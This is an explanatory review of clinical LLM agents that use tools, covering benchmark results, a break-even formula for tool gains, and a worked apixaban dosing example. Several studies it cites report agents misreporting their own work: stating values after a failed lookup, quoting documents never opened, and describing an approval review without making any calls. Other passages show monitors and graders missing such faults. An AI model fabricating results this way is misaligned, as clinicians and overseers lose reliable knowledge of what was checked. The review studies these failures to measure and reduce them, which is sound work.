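Tools can help even when they add no information. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tests whether models respond properly when someone changes a detail in a patient's chart. In one version, the prompt contained the whole chart, while in the other, the model had to request it one section at a time, from ten sections such as medications and laboratory results. Five of six models scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher with the tool, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0%. The best score was still only 27.3%. The models typically made seven or eight calls per case, so they still read most of the chart. Perhaps requesting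 a section made them attend to it more closely.

### The same toolbox can help and hurt

ReflecTool's benchmark covers enough tasks to show where tools help and where they don't. Besides their own system, Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2-72B as an agent without the toolbox and as a ReAct agent with it. Some of the largest changes were:

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA: questions from research abstracts | 37.4 | 62.4 |
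| EHRSQL: questions about a patient database | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| EHR-Halt: database questions that have no answer | 40.8 | 55.8 |
| MedCalc: medical calculations | 29.9 | 26.5 |
| LongHealthQA: questions about long patient files | 81.0 | 62.8 |
| LongHalt: the same kind of files with the answer removed | 70.8 | 58.5 |

Scores on exam questions hardly changed. MedQA, which resembles a medical licensing exam, went from 72.5 to 72.4.

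The gains are mostly on tasks where a tool can fetch the answer. PubMedQA's questions come from published abstracts, and the search tool covers PubMed, so the agent can sometimes find the paper a question came from, as it did in the liver cancer example. On EHR-Halt, a query that returns nothing is good evidence that the database doesn't contain the answer.

The drop on long patient files, which run to more than 22,000 tokens, probably has the opposite cause. A model without tools reads the whole file in its prompt, while the agent can search the file and retrieve selected passages. If the search misses the relevant passage, the agent has less information than the model alone. LongHalt tests whether a model can tell that an answer is missing, which is also harder after seeing only part of the file.

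Better tool use recovered some of the losses. With ReflecTool's memory and candidate selection, the calculation score rose to 36.8, above the score without tools, but LongHealthQA reached only 66.5, far below 81.0. *Medmarks* (2026) also finds that calculation tools help some models and hurt others.

Much of this doesn't show in the averages. The average score on the four knowledge tasks rose from 69.1 to 76.5, mostly because of PubMedQA. The data understanding average barely changed, from 52.5 to 53.3, because a large gain in recognising medical terms offset the loss on long files.

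On the three trustworthiness tests that the model took both with and without tools, it averaged 57.1 with them and 56.2 without. The published trustworthiness average falls from 56.2 without tools to 49.0 with them because the second figure includes an image test that the model couldn't take without tools, and on which the agent scored 24.8. The published overall totals, 50.6 without tools and 53.3 with them, aren't directly comparable either, because only the second includes image tasks. Across the four shared dimensions, with trustworthiness limited to the three shared tests, the totals are 50.6 and 54.6.

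The gain from tools also depends on the baseline. Both versions in the table used an agent-style prompt with one worked example. On PubMedQA, Qwen2-72B scored 53.0 with an ordinary prompt, compared with 37.4 for the agent without tools. Measured against the ordinary prompt, the gain falls from 25 points to about nine. On the four numerical tasks (calculation plus three sets of database questions), the model averaged 31.1 with an ordinary prompt, while the agent averaged 24.5 without tools and 31.4 with them. The gain there falls from 6.9 points to 0.3.

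### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when gains of this kind outweigh the losses. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to clinical data. Suppose that the model alone answers correctly with probability $a$. Adding tools rescues a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones. The accuracy with tools is then

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)r.$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the tools correct. Tools raise accuracy if the rescued answers outnumber the spoiled ones, so that $(1-a)r > ah$, or

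$$h < \frac{r(1-a)}{a}.$$

The table gives the largest share of right answers that tools can spoil before they stop paying off.

| Accuracy of the model alone | Tools rescue 80% of errors | Tools rescue 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 4% |
| 95% | 4% | 2% |

If a toolbox corrects 80% of a model's wrong answers but changes 15% of its right answers to wrong ones, a model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right alone gains 32 and loses nine, ending with 83. A model that gets 90 right gains only eight and loses 13.5, ending with 84.5. The same toolbox raises the first model's score by 23 points and lowers the second's by 5.5, because the second has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose.

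At the other extreme, if $r = 0.8$ and the model alone is right less than 44% of the time, tools raise accuracy even if they spoil every right answer. Ferber and colleagues' study is in this range. GPT-4 alone covered 33 of the 109 expected items and the agent covered 95, so the agent must have supplied at least 62 of the 76 that GPT-4 missed. This means $r$ was at least about 0.82, and $h$ could hardly matter because GPT-4 had so few right answers to spoil.

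Researchers have to compare the runs with and without tools question by question to measure $r$ and $h$ separately, because an overall accuracy figure combines them. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark from outside medicine, does this for agents that run a chemistry simulator. On questions where the simulator's output was short, GPT-5.2 lost 50% of the answers it had got right without tools, while Anthropic's Sonnet lost 9.1%. The agents had about the same amount of output to read on those questions, so $h$ depends on the controller as well as on the tools. Overall, the stronger models still did better with the simulator, but the weakest did worse.

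*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 11 small open models on 1,000 exam cases rewritten in different voices, including two in which patients describe their illness in their own words. In one pipeline, the model turned the story into a structured form, reasoned about it, and then used rule-based tools such as risk scores and a small drug database. On the cases in patients' own words, the full pipeline spoiled 34.2% of the answers that the models had got right directly, and accuracy fell from 54.7% to 49.5%. By the formula, the pipeline rescued about 30% of the models' errors, so it would have broken even if it had spoiled roughly 25% of their correct answers.

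Most of this damage came before any tool ran. With the structured form alone, the pipeline turned 27.5% of right answers into wrong ones. Someone comparing only the full pipeline with the model alone would have blamed the tools for errors caused by information missing from the form.

The rule also counts every error equally. A toolbox that fixes ten incomplete answers and causes one dangerous overdose would count as a success. A hospital could give dangerous errors more weight, which would lower the acceptable $h$ further.

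### What changes as models improve

If $r$ and $h$ stay the same, a better model gains less from its tools and may eventually do worse with them. A gain measured with GPT-4 may therefore not hold for the models of late 2026, which is a reason to repeat the comparison whenever a developer replaces the controller.

In practice, $r$ and $h$ will change too. A stronger controller may notice more implausible outputs, which lowers $h$. But the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder, and tools may rescue fewer of them. Older results don't show a simple link between a model's ability and how much it gains from aids. Schmidgall and colleagues gave several models six aids, some of which were only prompting methods. GPT-3.5 got worse with all six, while Llama-3 improved by up to 92% in relative terms with a notebook that carried its notes from one case to the next.

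A controller can also avoid much of the harm from tools by calling them only when its own answer is likely to be wrong. Meissa, the small trained controller for chest X-rays, did better when it chose whether to use tools than when it always or never used them.

Tools that mainly make up for a skill the model lacks seem the most likely to lose their value. *Ascent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses clinical databases. When its developers removed the specialised tools for turning questions into SQL, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the SQL itself and was about as accurate as before. It made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tool calls but finished sooner. The agent kept the tools that inspected the database and ran the queries, without which it couldn't have reached the data.

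*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) finds something similar for general-purpose agents that work with images. Turning their tools off often made little difference to accuracy, and occasionally improved it. Many successes that people might credit to tools seem to come from the model itself.

The probability $a$ therefore depends on the task as much as on the model. In the apixaban case, a strong model may well already know the three dosing criteria, so a drug database adds little and could return the wrong part of the label. But the model alone can only guess this morning's creatinine, so querying the patient's record will be worthwhile however good the model becomes.

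## How does an error pass along a chain of tool calls?

An agent that looks up a patient's creatinine can still retrieve the wrong value, and the dose it calculates from that value will look just like a correct one. Errors like this are easier to trace if we sort them by where they enter the chain.

### Seven kinds of error

| Error | In the apixaban case | Can a model without tools make it? |
|---|---|---|
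| Wrong tool, or none | The agent never queries the record | No, it has no tools to choose from |
| Wrong arguments | It swaps two digits of the patient number | No, though it can confuse two patients in one prompt |
| Wrong output from the right tool | The laboratory filed someone else's result under this patient | No, though a clinician can paste in a wrong value |
| Output misread or ignored | It receives two results and uses the older one | Yes, with any text in its prompt |
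| Output invented without a call | It reports a creatinine that it never looked up | Yes, as an ordinary made-up fact |
| Stopping too early | It gives a dose before checking the other medicines | Yes, as an incomplete answer |
| Wrong or repeated change to the record | It orders the drug twice | No, a person has to enter the order |

Three of these errors can occur without tools, but tools can make them harder to spot. For example, a clinician knows that a creatinine value from a chatbot with no access to the record is a guess, but the same value from an agent looks like a laboratory result.

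"Wrong output from the right tool" covers only correct calls. If the agent requests the wrong patient's creatinine and gets it, the tool has worked properly and the error is in the arguments. Unnecessary calls go in the first row.

Other researchers classify these errors differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier list of seven errors that mostly concern the form of a call, such as a wrong argument name or a tool that doesn't exist. It also cites evidence that when a request leaves out a required argument, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. *ToolFailBench* (2026) gives each response a single label, so it can distinguish a model that skips the tool from one that calls it and ignores the result.

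One error often leads to another. *FAMA* (2026) describes agents that misread a long tool output and then use the wrong detail in later calls, even though the correct one is still in their context. An agent can also retrieve a result but fail to carry it through to its answer. Liu and colleagues show a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 found a relevant diagnosis code in the record, left it out of its output, and reached the wrong clinical conclusion.

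### The apixaban patient with one fault at a time

The patient is 81, weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. Each row below adds one fault and leaves every other step correct.

| Fault | What the agent works with | Resulting dose, twice daily | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's creatinine | 1.2 mg/dL | 5 mg, wrong | The date of the result |
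| 141 µmol/L read as mg/dL | 141 mg/dL | 2.5 mg, right | An impossible value |
| 1.6 mg/dL compared with a threshold in µmol/L | 1.6 against 133 | 5 mg, wrong | The units, if the answer gives both |
| Another patient's record | 0.9 mg/dL, for example | 5 mg, wrong | The patient number in the call |
| The 2014 drug label | The same three criteria | 2.5 mg, right | The revision date |
| The part of the label on treating clots | A different dosing rule | 10 mg for a week, then 5 mg, wrong | The heading of the passage |
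| An invented creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL, for example | 5 mg, wrong | No creatinine query in the log |
| No check of other medicines, in a patient taking ritonavir | The three criteria only | 2.5 mg, but the patient should avoid the combination | A missing call in the log |
| The order sent twice | The right dose | Two orders of 2.5 mg, so possibly 5 mg in total | A duplicate order |

The most implausible number in the table does not harm this patient, who is over the threshold in either unit. A creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL is about 141 µmol/L, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives the threshold as 1.5 mg/dL or 133 µmol/L. But any plausible value in µmol/L is far above 1.5, so an agent that compares µmol/L values with the mg/dL threshold would find that every patient meets the creatinine criterion. An 81-year-old with healthy kidneys would then get half the proper dose. If the agent made the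 reverse mistake and compared 1.6 with 133, hardly any patient would meet the criterion, and neither number would look odd.

The same misread value can also have a different effect in a different rule. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

$$\frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}.$$

The result for this patient is about 37 mL/min with 1.6 mg/dL, but 0.4 mL/min with 141. Medsinfo's *Eliquis PI*, an Australian product document, rules out apixaban below 25 mL/min, so an agent that followed it using the 0.4 result would withhold the drug.

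An outdated rule can likewise affect some patients and not others. The FDA's August 2014 label for apixaban has the same three criteria as the April 2025 label, but it also lists clarithromycin, an antibiotic, as an example of a drug that requires halving the apixaban dose. The FDA has since removed clarithromycin from those examples. An agent using the old label would therefore halve the dose for a patient who takes 5 mg of apixaban with clarithromycin. Every page of the archived label has a notice that it may not be the latest version, but a tool that returns only the dosing paragraph would probably omit the notice.

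Most of these signs appear in the log of calls or in details such as dates, so a clinician who reads only the dose, "5 mg twice daily", has nothing to check. Software that grades agents can also miss a skipped step. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, removed a laboratory check from 38 MedAgentBench runs, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38.

### Errors that arrive without an error message

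A silent tool error is a wrong output that arrives in the normal format with no error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing error message matters. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin, forced it to call a tool, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. They counted a response as dishonest if the model either stated a value as fact or gave a false reason for not giving one.

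| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0% |
| "OK", with the output cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

Each row has only 86 questions (172 for the first), but the pattern is clear. The model reported the failure reliably when the tool signalled it and much less reliably when it had to detect the problem itself. Instructing the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. This should help when the value is missing or garbled, but it seems much less likely to help with last year's creatinine, which is a valid value with the wrong date.

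### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and one wrong step ruins the answer, a chain of $n$ steps produces a correct answer with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, that probability is 77% for five steps, 60% for ten, and 25% for 27, the average number of tool calls in PhysicianBench. An agent would need about 99% accuracy per step to complete ten steps correctly 90% of the time.

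These figures are a useful warning but a poor forecast, since agents can repair some errors and the steps aren't really independent.

Suppose first that the agent notices and repairs a share $c$ of its wrong steps. Each step then ends up right with probability

$$p + (1-p)c.$$

If the agent repairs half of its errors, this rises from 95% to 97.5%, and ten steps succeed together 78% of the time.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give some idea of what $c$ might be. They used fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose, in 2,100 runs of general file, database and web tasks. The four agents still reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs, from 18.9% with Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V4. Using 45.6% for $c$ would put the ten-step figure at about 76%. (This is a little generous, because in 118 of the runs the agent never made the call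 that was supposed to fail.)

But $c$ depends heavily on the fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agents found the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, but they openly failed in 78.1%. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, they were right more often, in 39.5% of runs, but gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3%. In 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. A second model that monitored the agents, helped by checks written in code, cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with incomplete data. The monitor started after an error message, which incomplete data usually didn't produce.

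Shared causes of failure also change the figure. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed ranges from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Independent steps give 60%, near the bottom of this range, so clustered failures usually spoil fewer runs. But they can also make a spoiled run look more convincing. An agent with the wrong patient number will retrieve the wrong creatinine, weight and medicines, and these will all be consistent with each other.

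Some tasks are also harder than others. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, ran every agent three times on each task. The best agent succeeded in 28.0% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded all three times on about 2% of tasks, but it did so on 18.7%.

An early mistake can also make later steps worse. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark of intensive-care agents, found that the agents commit too strongly to early interpretations and then ignore later evidence. One agent's score for recommending actions rose from 0.526 to 0.601 when its stored insights were removed.

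Shared causes of error also make combined checks less effective. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives formulas for combining several language models as judges. If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 6.4%. Adding a second and third checker built on the same model may therefore reduce errors less than a hospital expects.

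### What happens after one wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how often an early error reaches the final answer. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Gurram ran each task twice with the same model. In one run, software intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's number, a related drug, or a date 180 days off. The agent had already written the correct call, so it could catch the error only by noticing that the tool's output didn't fit the request.

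| | Wrong answers, normal run | Wrong answers, altered run |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| 376 pairs in which the altered run had no rejected calls | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The overall increase of 22 points understates the danger because it includes 351 pairs in which the agent ran no tool and was wrong both times. In the 376 pairs where the altered call went through, the increase was 44.7 points, and 67.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run, so the 44.7-point increase describes them but is not a clean causal estimate.

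Altogether, 286 right answers became wrong. In 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, and in most of those it also reported values that the correct output didn't support. In another 39 it refused to answer, a failure the user can at least see.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well notice more errors. Two of the seven hardly got worse, but not because they resisted the error. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was almost never a call to corrupt. An agent that doesn't use its tools can look very robust in this kind of test.

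The size of the increase also depended heavily on how Gurram scored the answers. The main measure, which used software to compare the calls and reported values with the correct tool outputs, showed an increase of 22 points. When three language models judged the same pairs by their final answers, the increase was only 2.5 points. The judges' reference texts described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't include the correct temperature to check against. Gurram also withdrew the propagation probability of about 0.62 reported in earlier versions of the study, after finding that the method behind it didn't measure propagation.

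### Results from tools that never ran

Gurram also looked for answers that reported a tool's result when no tool had run. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The harness caused much of this. In 469 runs with commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the call. The user would have received the model's prediction of the result instead of the tool's output. A harness could prevent this by making the model stop after it writes a call, or by rejecting any answer that follows a call that hasn't run.

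An invented lookup can even produce the right answer. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from technical datasheets. A formatting setting had accidentally blocked one model, Qwen, from calling any tools. It still gave correct values, along with made-up quotations from a document it had never opened. Every value would have passed a check, and only the log of tool calls revealed the problem. A clinical agent could do the same with the apixaban criteria, which a model may know from its training, but its answer would be out of date if the FDA changed the rule.

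### Failures when the tools work

Tool faults aren't always the main cause of failure. In χ-Bench, agents handle insurance approvals and coordinate patients' care, using 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The 75 tasks are hard but feasible. A healthcare worker completed 13 of the 15 they tried. Chen, Metelski and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness in 6,750 runs and assigned one main cause to each of the 5,886 failures.

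| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning: the agent had the facts but judged them wrongly | 35.4% |
| Unfinished workflow: it never took a required step | 23.3% |
| Stuck: it ran out of time, went in circles or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Policy: it misread the text of a rule | 13.2% |
| Tool use: it sent a malformed or misdirected call | 10.7% |
| Harness: the surrounding software crashed | 1.0% |
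| Hallucination: it asserted something that its input contradicted or didn't support | 0.8% |

In one unfinished run, an agent preparing a request for shoulder surgery had all the information it needed, and the system warned that 16 required fields were still empty. The agent stopped without filling them in and recommended submitting the form as a next step. In another run, Grok 4.3 described the whole review of a cataract case, including a nurse's assessment and a physician's approval, without making any tool calls.

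Most of the tool-use errors came from the DeepAgents harness, where a single malformed call could end the run. A harness that tolerated malformed calls would have let the agent try again, though retrying doesn't always help. When Kimi K2.6 left a prefix off a tool's name, the error message listed the correct names, but the agent never used one.

The percentages also make the division between causes look firmer than it is. Fixed rules and Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels, and each run got only one label even if it had several errors. By the classification used here, many unfinished workflows are also tool errors, because the agent failed to make a call that the task required. Counting all unfinished workflows as tool errors would raise the tool-related share from 10.7% to 34%. Because χ-Bench doesn't plant false outputs in its tools, the 10.7% covers mistakes in making calls but not the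 harm from believing a wrong result.

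## Why do agents call the wrong tool, or none?

In published tests, most agents skip a tool they need more often than they call one they don't need. Even Ferber and colleagues' cancer agent, which did well overall, missed 8 of its 64 required calls. A call may be missing because the model was confident enough to answer without the tool, stopped trying after an error, or wrote the call in a format that the harness couldn't read. Many benchmarks record only that the agent failed, so the cause is often hard to identify.

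### One benchmark, three ways to run the model

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks based on CT scans, pathology slides, scanned reports and other medical images. The agents had five tools. One extracted text from an image, one described the whole image and one described a chosen region. The other two were a calculator and a Google search that returned saved results, so that every model searched the same material.

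The questions didn't mention the tools. One task showed a gallbladder with an extra sac and asked the agent to identify the organ and say whether the variant was common or rare. In the reference trajectory for this task, the agent describes the image and then searches for how common such a duplication is. A language model drafted the reference trajectories, technical annotators ran and corrected them, and clinicians checked the medical content. The trajectories average 3.1 tool calls.

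All 18 models first chose their own tools. Ashraf and colleagues then also tested three of them with the correct tool supplied at each step, so the model only had to write the arguments and the answer. In a separate test, the researchers gave several models the question and the image without tools. The table shows the answer scores out of 100, with a dash where they published no result.

| Model | Chose tools itself | Given the correct tool at each step | No tools |
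|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 66.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 49.5 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1 | – | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | – | 30.8 |

When the models chose their own tools, 64.2% of runs hit an interface error, such as a malformed call, and 99.2% made fewer calls than the reference trajectory. The first error was in the interface in 58.3% of failures and in the choice of tool in 41.6%. In one run, GPT-5.4 added a written interpretation to the arguments of its first call, which made the call invalid. The interpretation also wrongly described an abdominal CT as a chest CT, and the model then diagnosed a clot in the lungs instead of one in the veins of the gut and liver.

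Ashraf and colleagues conclude that agents are limited mainly by poor control, meaning they struggle to keep a valid loop going, pick the right tool and stop at the right time. They think the models have much of the medical ability they need but can't use it reliably when they run the loop themselves.

### How much of the failure comes from the test?

GPT-5.4 scored almost twice as high without tools as it did when choosing them, which suggests that medical knowledge wasn't its main limit. But the test's format caused many of the failures, so the results don't show that the model is bad at choosing tools.

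The agents had to write each call as plain text, with labels for the thought, the tool and its input, instead of using the function-calling interface. GPT-5.4-mini followed the required format in only 5.4% of steps. In *ToolFailBench*, which used the function-calling interface, the same model called the right tool and reported its result faithfully in 79.1% of tasks. Those tasks were easier, since each needed just one call, but the gap is so large that the format probably contributed a lot to it.

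The 99.2% figure is also weaker evidence of failure than it appears. The prompt told the models to answer directly if they already knew the answer, while the instructions for drafting reference trajectories required at least two tool calls per task. A model that answered directly because it could read the answer from the image would be following its prompt but still count as under-calling. GPT-5.4 made fewer calls than the reference on every task, including the ones it got right.

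Interface errors alone don't explain the low scores, though. Ashraf and colleagues report that runs without such an error were right 12.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% for all runs. Both figures are well below the main scores, apparently because they use a different measure of accuracy. They imply that runs with an error were right about 9.9% of the time, a gap of only about two points. But runs without interface errors can include those where the model never tried to call a tool, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either.

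Following the reference trajectory did not guarantee a right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 never started with the reference trajectory's first tool, yet it had the second-highest score of the 18 models. Across all models, only 2.8% of the 36 runs that matched at least the first two reference steps were right, though Ashraf and colleagues warn that these runs come from the hardest tasks.

The best evidence for their conclusion is that GPT-5.4 improved by 18 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 35 when they were given the correct tool at each step. But giving them the tool also keeps the loop going and determines how many steps they take. A fairer test of tool choice would use the function-calling interface in both conditions and change only who picks the tool.

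### Why did correct routing do worse than no tools?

GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower with the correct tools than with none. When it was given the correct tools, most of the planning had already been done for it, so Ashraf and colleagues' claim that recognising medical content in a single turn is easier than planning a workflow can't explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is that many tasks didn't need the tools. Most began as questions about a single image that a model could usually answer in one step, and annotators then rewrote them to require several steps. The image tools return short descriptions that contain much less information than the image. If GPT-5.4 can read a scan better than the tool can describe it, a correct tool call may still give it worse information than it already had. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got exactly the same score as GPT-5.4 with correct routing,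 perhaps because both relied on the same tool outputs.

Some of the gap could also come from chance and from errors in the answer key. With 107 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. One printed example gives "coronal" as the correct view for a neck MRI, but the reference trajectory describes a round airway in the middle with matching tissue on both sides, which sounds more like an axial slice.

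Tools would clearly have helped in other cases. When asked to compare normal and mutant mouse kidneys, GPT-5.4 called no tools and described the mutant kidneys as smaller and less branched. According to the reference answer, they were larger and more branched.

A clinician also reviewed 144 runs by four of the models and gave their reasoning an average score of 28.5 out of 100, so the agents in this test did reason poorly, whatever the cause.

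GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the strongest models in the study, and their developers have since released better ones. In the non-medical decoy-tool study discussed below, one later model, Claude Opus 4.8, sent an average of only 1% of its calls to the wrong tools.

### Four failures that look alike in a final score

*ToolFailBench* uses 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to distinguish four kinds of tool-use failure. In 750 tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the model learned a price of about $180 in training. An answer of $180 shows that the model didn't use the result. The other 250 tasks are general questions that the model should answer without a tool.

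Each task has two stages. The model first decides whether to call a tool, and the harness returns the prepared value if it does. The model then writes its answer with further calls switched off. A set of fixed rules and two language models label the result by majority vote. The four failures are:

- **Skipped call:** the model doesn't make a valid call to the tool it needs.
- **Ignored result:** it calls the tool but doesn't use the value that comes back.
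- **Invented output:** it adds details, such as dates or figures, that the tool didn't return.
- **Needless call:** it uses a tool for a question that doesn't need one.

The table gives results, in percent, for six of the 19 models. The first four columns cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the general questions.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented output | Needless call |
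|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On the tool tasks, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by skipping the call. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, more often ignored the tool's result. Both Llama models called tools on most of the general questions, but Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the larger Llama model, never did. Size therefore can't explain the difference, and training seems a more likely cause.

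The skipped-call figures probably include some calls to the wrong tool, because the judges' instructions count these as skips. They also include cases where a model reported using a tool it never ran. GLM-4-9B, which is not among the 19 models, ran no tools but sometimes attributed its made-up values to a named tool.

Medicine accounts for 200 of the tasks, with tools for drugs, laboratory values, guidelines and interactions, but its results aren't published separately in full. A chart shows how often models ignored tool results in each field, but doesn't give a number for medicine. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, so the average across fields may not be a good guide to medicine.

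A high score on this benchmark also doesn't prove that an agent handles tools safely. The published finance prompt tells the model to treat whatever a tool returns as true, even if it seems wrong, though the model is allowed to flag its doubts afterwards. An agent that repeats every false laboratory value would score very well under that rule.

### Looking for an abnormality that isn't there

Some agents have the opposite problem and keep calling tools after they have enough information. Chen and colleagues describe several such cases in Meissa, their small trained controller for medical images. In one, Meissa was asked what might explain the normal-looking chest X-ray of an 18-year-old with bronchiolitis obliterans, a disease of the small airways. It called one tool after another in search of an abnormality and reached the 25-step limit without answering.

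Tools couldn't help here because the question already implied that the X-ray was normal. Answering it required the medical knowledge that this disease can leave an X-ray looking normal. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meissa hadn't learned to stop when the answer depends on the absence of a finding. An agent has an obvious place to stop once it sees a tumour, but when it finds nothing, there is always another abnormality to look for.

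More calls don't necessarily make the agent rely on the results, either. Asked in a different question for the findings on the same X-ray, Meissa made six tool calls, none of which found anything wrong. It then described a thickened, irregular airway that no tool had reported, and chose the wrong answer.

Another mistake came from misunderstanding what a tool does. A 70-year-old woman had a large mass in the left side of her chest. Meissa used a localisation tool to look for "tension pneumothorax", a dangerous build-up of air around the lung. The tool returned a location, and Meissa treated this as proof that the condition was present, even though another tool's output had indicated that it wasn't. The correct diagnosis was a teratoma, a type of tumour.

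Chen and colleagues explain that this tool returns coordinates for any phrase, whether or not the finding is there, though it returned nothing for two phrases in the bronchiolitis case. The tool is meant to locate a finding, but Meissa used it to check whether the finding was present. A segmenter caused a similar error by marking a large area as "gastrointestinal tissue" in a microscope image of a fungus.

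Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how common each pattern is. Meissa is also a small model, so larger models may make these mistakes less often.

### What makes the choice hard?

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested which parts of a tool's name, description and argument list mislead the controller. Eight models received 12 working tools for weather, arithmetic, files, searches and databases, plus decoys, each with one specific flaw. The type of decoy a model calls is therefore a clue to why it chose wrongly.

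The table shows how often the models called each type of decoy, as a share of the tasks that included it. There are six hosted models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Decoy | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be more powerful than the task requires | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs access rights that its description doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
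| Covers only one special case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sounds like the right tool but returns old stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Carries an outdated version or date | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Requires an input that the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Hospitals could easily have tools with the same flaws. A drug lookup based on the 2014 apixaban label would be outdated, and a dose calculator for patients with a clot would be too specific for someone with atrial fibrillation. The hosted models mostly avoided decoys like these when the flaw was clear from the description, but it may not be as clear in a real hospital tool.

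The hosted models were much more easily swayed by impressive claims in tool descriptions. Asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 passed over the ordinary converter and called one described as having "research-grade" accuracy. Anand and Chattaraj count this as a reasoning failure, which seems a little harsh, because nothing in the description showed that the advanced tool was worse. Missing an access requirement is also hard to count as a reasoning failure when the description leaves it out. Whether or not the choice was reasonable, a hospital's agent may call a vendor's tool more often because it is described as "advanced", even if its results are no better.

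Newer or more expensive models weren't always safer. An average of 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls per task went to decoy tools, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 31.1% for GPT-4.1. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.1% and 4.9%.

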